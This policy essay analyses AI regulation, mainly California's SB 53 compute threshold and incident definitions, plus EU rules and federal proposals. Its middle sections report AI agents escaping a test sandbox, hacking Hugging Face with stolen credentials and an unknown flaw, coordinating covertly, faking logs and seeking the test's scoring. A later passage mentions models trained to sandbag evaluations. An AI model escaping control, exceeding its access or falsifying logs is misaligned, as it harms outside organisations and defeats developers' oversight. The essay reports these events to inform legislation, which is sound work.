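New York and Illinois have since passed laws that, like California's SB 53, cover transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits SB 53 with inspiring both laws. Companies can comply more easily when state laws are similar, but states that copy California's definitions may also repeat its mistakes.

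### Estimating a model's training compute

A simple formula gives a good estimate of the operations in an ordinary training run:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words the model learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes a prediction. It takes part in about four more when the training software works out how to improve the prediction. Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the formula counts only these active ones.

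For a model with 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^25

This model is well above the EU's compute threshold but has used less than a fifth of the compute needed to reach California's. To reach California's threshold without making the model bigger, the developer would need to train it on about 167 trillion tokens. Even if reinforcement learning doubled total compute to 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the model would not be a frontier model under SB 53.

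The formula leaves out some of the computing that makes a model capable. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, once took 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Developers now rely much more on other methods, such as having one model write training material for another.

Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations and keeps it for internal use. It then uses that model to generate training data for a small one, whose own training takes only 2 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 covers the large model, but the small one, which the public uses, appears to fall outside the definition even though it has learned much of what the large model can do. The AI Act's preamble partly addresses this problem by counting the compute used to generate training data.

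That compute can be most of the total. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre uses AlphaGo Zero as a case study in a report on measuring training compute. The program learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and those games took far more compute than adjusting the program afterwards.

Companies train small models this way mainly because they are cheaper to run, so the practice is not in itself evidence of evasion. But it would also be convenient for a company that wanted to stay below the threshold.

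### How a fixed threshold ages

The same amount of compute produces a better model each year as developers improve their methods. Ho et al. (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that compute efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations, California's threshold, would take about 1.7 × 10^25 operations a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. After about 15 months, a new model could match it while staying below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

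Meanwhile, as training budgets grow, more models exceed any fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Many of those would be far behind the best models of the time. A fixed threshold can therefore come to cover unremarkable models from companies with large budgets while missing capable ones from companies that train efficiently.

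Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, set at a fraction of the largest training run so far. They expected it to cover a much steadier number of models. But a developer planning next year's model could not be sure where the threshold would be, and an efficient model could still fall below it.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published figures that suggest California's threshold is already out of date. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A forum post the next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), quoted Anthropic as saying that "in many cases they used considerably less" and noted its clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning.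 Another user replied that the wording does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more.

Fourteen months after California adopted its definition of a frontier model, most new models from Anthropic, a leading developer, did not meet it. Anthropic may still count as a frontier developer because of its largest models, but SB 53 does not require it to publish reports on models outside the definition or to report incidents involving them.

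Nothing suggests that Anthropic trained its models to avoid the law. It had endorsed SB 53 in 2025, and any developer would like to get the same ability from less computing. Ordinary engineering has made the threshold outdated, as it did the leaf-blower ban's limit on engine size, and the remedy is to update the number. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would make up for about 15 months of progress.

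Kaplan's article mainly discusses a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before later training. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss and not pass each one until they could monitor their models well enough. Loss measures the result of pretraining, so it reflects efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. But Kaplan points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. That omission would be serious for a rule about hacking, since models that are better at coding also tend to be better at hacking.

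### Why legislators use compute anyway

Developers have to plan their computing before they train a model, so they can know in advance whether a compute threshold will apply. Dangerous abilities are harder to predict, and testing for them takes time and experts. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to favor definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can check.

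A high threshold also spares small developers. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a real training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that speed, reaching California's threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the cost is about $140 million, so no university laboratory will cross the threshold by accident. Reaching the EU's threshold would cost about $14 million.

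*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute thresholds as a first filter. Regulators would use them to find models that deserve a closer look, then test those models and assess their risks before deciding on precautions. The paper also recommends updating the thresholds and combining them with other measures.

This is a good argument for a threshold with light consequences. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer loses some time writing a report. The argument is weaker for models below it, because nobody has to take the closer look that might show they are dangerous. The EU reduces this risk by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold, but California has no equivalent.

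Outsiders also have difficulty checking how much compute a model used. They can estimate it from a company's chips and spending, but Kaplan said that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. A regulator relying on those estimates could have wrongly concluded that SB 53 covered some models.

### The attack

Hugging Face is an online platform where developers share AI models and data. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well unreleased models could hack, with many safeguards off, on computers that were supposed to be isolated. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on July 21 that its AI had escaped from this test environment. The AI had broken into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

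*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI would score the test. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that they also faked parts of their activity logs.

John Lindsay of OpenAI told California Assembly committees at a hearing on August 10 that three unusual conditions had coincided: the agents had improvised a way to pass information between tests, one internal model was highly persistent, and the safeguards were reduced. He said OpenAI had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

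After the attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organizations. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that an outside contractor had left the tests connected to the internet by mistake. One of the models involved was not a frontier model. Meta also disclosed unauthorized access by its AI.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, acknowledged that the state had learned of these events through voluntary disclosures. He said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53, but did not specify which threshold.

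### Which part of SB 53 failed

Comments at the hearing suggested that compute was part of the explanation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was no secret that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. Guru asked whether the state should lower the amount of training that makes a model "frontier". But the Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident, an explanation based on the type of incident rather than the size of the model. Neither Snow nor the office in its later statement gave a compute figure for the models in the attack.

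OpenAI takes in billions of dollars a year, and the duty to report incidents also applies to smaller frontier developers, so revenue can't have been the obstacle.

The wording of the law gives a clearer answer than the officials did. Suppose that every model in the attack had used more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI would still have had to report the attack only if it was one of four types of "critical safety incident":

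| What SB 53 makes reportable | How the Hugging Face attack compares |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's trained parameters, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | No reported harm on that scale |
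| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was reported hurt |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior | Arguable |

The attack could qualify only under the last definition, which does not require an injury. Agents that fake their logs are deceiving their developer, and a successful attack by hundreds of them might well show that a catastrophe has become more likely. The agents were taking part in a test, but the law excludes only tests designed to elicit such deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. If the models were large enough, the state could have made a reasonable case that the attack was reportable.

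Without that argument, the law would not have covered the attack, however much compute the models had used. The incident definition therefore failed more clearly than the compute threshold did. The threshold may have failed too, but lowering it would not by itself have made the attack clearly reportable.

This was a mistake in effects-based drafting. The legislature had foreseen such an event, since its definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But it required a loss of control to be reported only if someone was hurt. Incident reports are meant to warn officials before a worse event, and much of that warning is lost if reporting is required only after an injury.

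The public may also have expected SB 53 to cover more than its text does. A California State Senate press release on the bill had described reportable incidents as including "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control", without mentioning injury.

The EU's law sets a lower bar for property damage, because it counts serious harm to property as a serious incident with no minimum in euros. But its duties fall on developers that put models on the EU market, so it is uncertain how they would apply to an attack by an internal prototype.

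Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to report incidents that raised the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested. So Wiener is probably right that it covered this type of incident. But SB 1047 also had a threshold of 10^26 operations, along with a test based on training cost. If the models in the attack were below that threshold, the bill could have missed them too.

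SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, whereas OpenAI chose whether to admit investigators and on what terms. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to events from June 26 through July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything SB 53 would have produced. That may be true of this attack, but a company with more to hide could disclose less.

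### California's suit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two broad laws that do not mention AI. The unfair competition law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, much as Section 5 of the FTC Act does. Public-nuisance law lets officials act against conditions that endanger a community's health or interfere with its use of property. Neither law depends on how much compute OpenAI used or whether the attack was a "critical safety incident".

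One of Bonta's two main claims is that OpenAI misled people by saying it tested dangerous models under strict controls. According to the complaint, for weeks before the attack the company had ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' computers. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it.

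The other claim is that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. The complaint says that OpenAI's agents have also attacked foreign government databases containing health information and gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems. It adds that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

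The state wants a judge to order safer practices and impose civil penalties. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from practices the state considers risky, Boone reports. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the attack, OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions.

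The complaint contains only the state's allegations, and the court has not ruled on them. The deception claim is the more conventional one, because the state can compare OpenAI's statements with the company's records. The nuisance claim would extend an old doctrine to a new area. California's local governments have used the doctrine against manufacturers before. They sued makers of lead paint in 2000 but did not settle until 2019, for $305 million.

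OpenAI could argue that the legislature dealt with this subject in SB 53 and chose narrower duties. But the duties in SB 53 expressly add to those under other laws, which weakens that argument.

If the state wins, the judge will have to decide what counts as adequate safeguards for testing AI. A vague order might not survive an appeal: a court threw out the FTC's data-security order against LabMD for being too vague. A detailed order would amount to safety rules for one company, written by a judge who is unlikely to be an expert on AI.

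The broad laws let California act without first amending its definitions, just as the FTC had opened its own investigation without doing so. But the state sued four months after the attack and says it still lacks basic facts. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A clear reporting duty would have given officials some of those details within 15 days.

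### Proposed changes to SB 53

In August, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Snow told the August hearing that his office was evaluating the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they needed to change. In November, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still had to make sure developers report enough information about serious incidents.

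The simplest fix would be to require companies to report a loss of control even if nobody is hurt. The Office of Emergency Services is reasonably concerned about receiving reports of every minor security problem, but reports of 80 losses of control at one large company would not overwhelm a state agency. If legislators wanted fewer reports, they could require them only when a model enters another organization's computers without permission. Investigators can usually establish whether that happened, whereas experts may disagree about whether an event shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

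Legislators would also have to decide which models the duty covers. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the compute line. One of Anthropic's three cases involved a model that was not at the frontier, so even a better definition of an incident could have missed it if the duty covered only frontier models. The legislature could require large developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models. The compute line would then help determine only which companies had to report.

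SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of "critical safety incident". Its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. The reviews may therefore lead to a better compute threshold but leave the injury requirement unchanged, unless legislators take that up themselves.

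## Proposals for general-purpose AI

Amending SB 53 would be the smallest fix, but legislators could also choose a different design. Five have serious support: rely on existing law, require advance approval from a new regulator, regulate particular uses, regulate models that show dangerous abilities in tests, or regulate the companies that build the most advanced models. Requiring advance approval gives a regulator a power without defining its scope, so a licensing law would still have to specify which models need a license.

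### Why general-purpose models are hard to target

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that a general-purpose model has no single job to test. An auditor can test software that predicts which borrowers will default by comparing its predictions with what borrowers did, and a second auditor should get the same result. But a general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft contracts and debug code, each with different dangers. These uses have little in common except the model's technical properties, such as its size and training compute, which are easy to measure but are poor guides to most harms.

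Wang and colleagues want regulators to target uses and consequences. They would let a technical feature trigger regulation only if three conditions hold: a technology-neutral rule is impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself; and the trigger's benefits outweigh its harms. By that test, a compute threshold is a poor basis for a rule against biased hiring, because discrimination law works without one. A threshold is easier to justify for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, because waiting for the first injury could be disastrous.

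They also doubt that anyone can judge a model's harms apart from its use. They are right about most harms, but the Hugging Face attack happened during OpenAI's own tests, before there was any customer or use to regulate.

### Existing law

In a 2023 white paper, the British government decided against creating an AI regulator. It asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, to apply five principles in their own fields. The principles cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. A medicines regulator knows more about diagnosis than a general AI agency would, and a company cannot escape its oversight by claiming that a diagnostic program is not AI.

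The American case for this approach relies more on the courts. Dickinson argues that legislators cannot gather the scattered knowledge they would need to write detailed rules for a fast-changing technology, and that agencies find rulemaking so burdensome that they seldom update their rules. He writes that legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general".

The main objection is that several companies may be involved in a single harm. Suppose a bank buys a model from its developer, a contractor fine-tunes it to assess loans, and the model rejects qualified applicants from one ethnic group. Wang and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to hold the makers of general-purpose products liable for what customers do with them. Telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes that people plan by phone. Product liability law can sometimes separate a defective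 part from the finished product, but fine-tuning changes the part itself, so a court might have to reconstruct every modification to find out who caused the harm.

Defenders can answer that the law can compensate the victim without first solving this puzzle. In product liability, an injured person can often sue every company in the chain of sale, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. That would help the loan applicants, but it would do less about a model that can hack hospitals, because a medicines regulator has no reason to inspect the model until someone sells it for medical use. The British plan included a central team to look for such gaps, but a regulator would still need the power to close them.

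### A regulator that approves models in advance

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed treating advanced models somewhat like aircraft, which must pass technical inspections before they enter service. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei cites the Federal Aviation Administration as an example and wants a government agency to be able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risk. Other proposals use nuclear licensing as the example. Under both approaches, the regulator could act before anyone is hurt, and developers would have to produce the evidence, since they have most of it.

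David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, called this a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans wait for driver's licenses. The objection is that licensing slows useful products and favors large companies that can handle the paperwork. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) pointed out that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies, including itself.

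Deciding what a model must do to pass is harder. Aircraft inspectors know what a plane is for and have a century of crash investigations to draw on, but nobody has a test that would show a general-purpose model to be safe. Without one, an agency might reject every model for lack of proof, or approve every model under political pressure.

Legislators could reduce this problem by letting companies proceed unless the agency finds a specific danger. They would also have to decide which activity needs permission, since approval before release would have come too late for the Hugging Face attack. The federal government has so far chosen a much lighter approach. An executive order of June 2, 2026, centered on a voluntary 30-day review, according to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026).

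### The EU's list of high-risk uses

Besides its rules for general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by use. It lists uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. A company that sells a system intended for a listed use must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and let people oversee it. A company that sells a system that only writes poems has none of these duties, so the cost of regulation falls on systems whose mistakes can do the most damage.

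The provider, meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, can decide that a system on the list is not high-risk after all. Under Article 6(3) of the act, the system must pose no significant risk of harm and must do at least one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's earlier assessment unless someone properly reviews it
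- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

The provider can classify its system without an official's prior agreement. It writes down its reasons before selling the system, registers the system in an EU database and shows the document to national authorities if they ask. An authority that disagrees can order the provider to comply with the rules, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid them.

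The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which includes automatically evaluating someone's likely performance at work. So a program that sorts job applications by language could be exempt, but one that scores applicants could not. This is a better safeguard than New York City's because the EU's profiling rule applies however much weight an employer gives the score.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them and no longer requiring providers to register systems they had exempted. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules for listed uses until December 2, 2027, but to keep the registration requirement. Without registration, inspectors would have struggled, as New York's did, to tell violations from lawful exemptions.

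General-purpose models fit this design badly. If a recruiter starts using a general chatbot to score applicants, then under the act the recruiter can count as the provider of a high-risk system, with duties that are hard to meet without knowing how the developer trained the model. The developer would normally have to help, but not if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The EU addresses this in a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which requires developers to give technical information to companies that build on them. That chapter also covers dangers missing from the list, such as a model's ability to hack.

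### Measured capability

A capability trigger depends on how a model performs in tests, such as whether it can break into a defended network without help. It measures the danger more directly than a count of operations does. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body in the Commerce Department, maintain a definition based on dangerous abilities.

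Such a trigger depends on reliable testing, and the rival plans assign the testing differently. OpenAI wants CAISI to become the government's main evaluator of frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, the largest developers would hire private testers licensed by the Commerce Department. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let evaluators certify themselves. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's prediction that these evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

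Licensing reduces that danger but does not remove it, because the developer still chooses and pays the tester. Under the FRONTIER Act, a tester would lose its license if the models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to act. But the bill would also shield testers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the license would be the main penalty they faced.

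A developer might also try to make a dangerous model score low. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues trained models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that reduced pollution when it detected an emissions test. Regulators can respond by letting testers fine-tune the model, which often brings out hidden abilities, and by retesting it after release.

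Low scores can also be honest mistakes, since a tester with poor tools may miss an ability that users discover a month later. It is therefore safer to use test results to add duties than to remove them. An early version of California's vetoed SB 1047 did both, as *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains. To account for improvements in efficiency, that version covered models trained with less than 10^26 operations if developers expected them to perform as well as a 2024 model above that threshold. But it also let a developer claim an exemption after deciding that its own model could not cause massive harm.

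Capability triggers have an unavoidable timing problem, since nobody can fully test a model before training it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) therefore recommends using capability tests alongside a compute threshold, not instead of one.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on research. The rules would cover all of a developer's work, including unreleased prototypes and the efficient Claude models that fall below California's compute threshold. A company would know from its accounts whether it was covered before it started training a model, and the regulator could examine how the company secures its computers and handles warnings from staff.

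Counting affiliates together, as they suggest, stops a developer from dividing its spending between companies with a common owner. It does not cover a legally independent partner that trains models for the developer under an exclusive contract, so a good definition would also count work that one company pays another to do. Companies that supply computing power could help expose such arrangements. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, SB 1047 would have put duties on these suppliers as well as on developers.

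A more basic weakness of entity-based regulation is that it can miss small but capable firms. Ten people with a stolen or freely available model could make it dangerous while spending far less than $1 billion. Supporters can reply that such a firm usually starts from something a large company built, so the best place to intervene is the large company's security. That argument is persuasive for stolen models, but less so for models that developers publish for anyone to download or copies that a small firm makes by training on a large model's answers.

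### Three federal proposals

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines a compute threshold with tests of company size. Its tiers count the revenue and AI development spending of a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months:

- **Every developer** of a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
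- **A large developer**, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, must also publish a safety plan, hire an independent auditor every year and register before it develops or operates a frontier model.
- **A very large developer**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also hire a licensed tester, which reports at least every six months.

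The bill would correct SB 53's most serious mistake by making a loss of control reportable even if nobody was hurt. Registration would require a filing and a fee, but not the government's approval. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, that tying coverage to large research investments would spare startups. Some large companies would also avoid the higher tiers, which require both spending and revenue. A laboratory that had spent $8 billion but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

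Anthropic's draft put its June policy framework into legal language. The framework covers developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research (Anthropic, 2026). It would therefore cover a laboratory with no sales if its model and research spending exceeded those thresholds.

| Proposal | Models covered | Companies covered | How the government could stop a model |
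|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 operations | All developers of such models, with more duties for larger ones | Emergency order from the Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's framework and draft | Above 10^25 operations | Those above a revenue or spending line | Federal court order, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligent systems and those with listed "precursor" traits | Any | The act itself would ban it |

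Sacks objected to Anthropic's lower compute line, writing that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is right that many startups could afford to cross 10^25 operations, but few would also meet the framework's revenue or spending test. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup with $500 million in annual revenue, though WIRED wrote that a handful of promising ones could reach that level. A company of that size can afford a safety team. The criticism would be much stronger against a bill that used the compute line alone.

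The two bills differ more over how to stop a model. Both set the threshold at a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Hashim explains that under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court to block a model, and the court would not defer to the department or the independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public, but the draft did not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model running.

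Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

The FRONTIER Act deals with both concerns reasonably well. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it but expires after 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The developer can demand a quick hearing at which the Commerce Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

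The superintelligence ban that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 is triggered by a system's capabilities. It lists precursor traits, which lets the government act before anyone builds the system the sponsors fear. But an ordinary product may already have one of these traits, and the magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalize today's AI. A broadly defined trait could do little damage if it only triggered testing or reporting, but a trait that makes a system illegal needs a much more exact definition.

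None of these proposals is law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise its draft after safety advocates criticized it.

### One model under five designs

Suppose a company called Tern spent $1.2 billion on AI research last year and had $30 million in revenue. In January it starts training Heron, a general-purpose model, using 4 × 10^25 operations. In April, Tern's own tests show that Heron can break into well-defended networks. Tern starts selling it in June as a general assistant, and in August a recruitment firm uses it to score job applicants. In October a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers.

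| Design | Who could act first | When |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | The FTC or a state attorney general, if Tern made misleading safety claims | June, or August for biased hiring and October for the hospital |
| Advance approval | The licensing agency | Before January if training needs a license, before June if only release does |
| Rules by use | The authority that enforces the list | August, and only over hiring |
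| Measured capability | The official tester | April, if Tern must share its results or admit testers |
| Entity-based regulation | The agency that supervises large developers | Before January, because of last year's spending |

The licensing agency could act that early only if its trigger covered Heron. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, Tern would not need to apply for a license. The FRONTIER Act would not cover Heron for the same reason, and the Commerce Secretary could not issue an emergency order even in October. Anthropic's framework would cover Tern because of the company's research spending. In the EU, Heron would exceed the 10^25 threshold, and Tern would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would do so.

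Suppose a ten-person company trains a smaller model on Heron's answers, using only 10^24 operations, and the copy can hack almost as well as Heron. The entity-based agency has no authority over this company, and the new model is below every compute threshold. A capability trigger would cover the model if someone thought to test it. Otherwise the government would have to rely on existing law, probably after an attack.

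### Drafting against evasion

A legislature can make any of these designs harder to evade by defining the product by its function. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so Tern could not avoid the definition by selling Heron as a writing aid. Because people can disagree about what counts as a wide range, the EU adds a numerical threshold to identify the models with the heaviest duties.

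The threshold creates only a rebuttable presumption, but the developer must meet the duties until the Commission accepts its evidence. This puts the burden of proof on the party that has the test results. The opposite presumption, that models below the threshold are exempt unless an official proves them dangerous, would reward developers for knowing or disclosing as little as possible.

Officials also need a way to regulate products below the threshold. The EU's power to designate individual models would cover Heron's copy, as the US export control bureau's letters did Nvidia's H20 chip. Designation needs published criteria and a right of appeal, or companies will fear that an official can use it to punish them.

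The FRONTIER Act has a strong rule against evasion, but it applies only after the government issues an emergency order. The order would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and would apply to later models trained "in substantial part" on the banned model's outputs. The definition of a frontier model could also cover models trained this way. New York's RAISE Act originally covered such models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that part, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate also needs fixing. It refers only to control "through an intermediary", so, read literally, it leaves out a subsidiary that a developer owns directly. This is presumably a drafting error, but a company could save a great deal of money by exploiting it.

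Scheduled revision keeps a definition current if the official in charge can change it in whichever direction is needed. LawAI recommends periodic reviews by a designated official with enough information and expertise, along with a clause that states the law's purpose. Since *Loper Bright*, such a clause could help a judge decide whether the law covers an unforeseen product. The FRONTIER Act would require an official to review its thresholds every two years and consider gains in efficiency, but it allows only increases, so the official could not lower the thresholds in response to those gains.

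Finally, a law should say what happens where regulators overlap. According to the summary from Trahan's office, federal bodies could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders. This avoids a repeat of the 5G dispute, in which two agencies controlled different parts of the same problem. The act would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports on "frontier AI", but it would preserve generally applicable laws. California could probably continue its suit against OpenAI, although the company might argue that a detailed safety order was one of the forbidden duties.

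If courts read "frontier AI" to include capable models below 10^26 operations, neither federal nor state safety rules would cover Heron. The courts closed a similar gap in 2018 by holding that AT&T was exempt from the FTC only while it acted as a common carrier. Congress could prevent this gap by overriding state safety rules only for the models and developers that federal duties cover.
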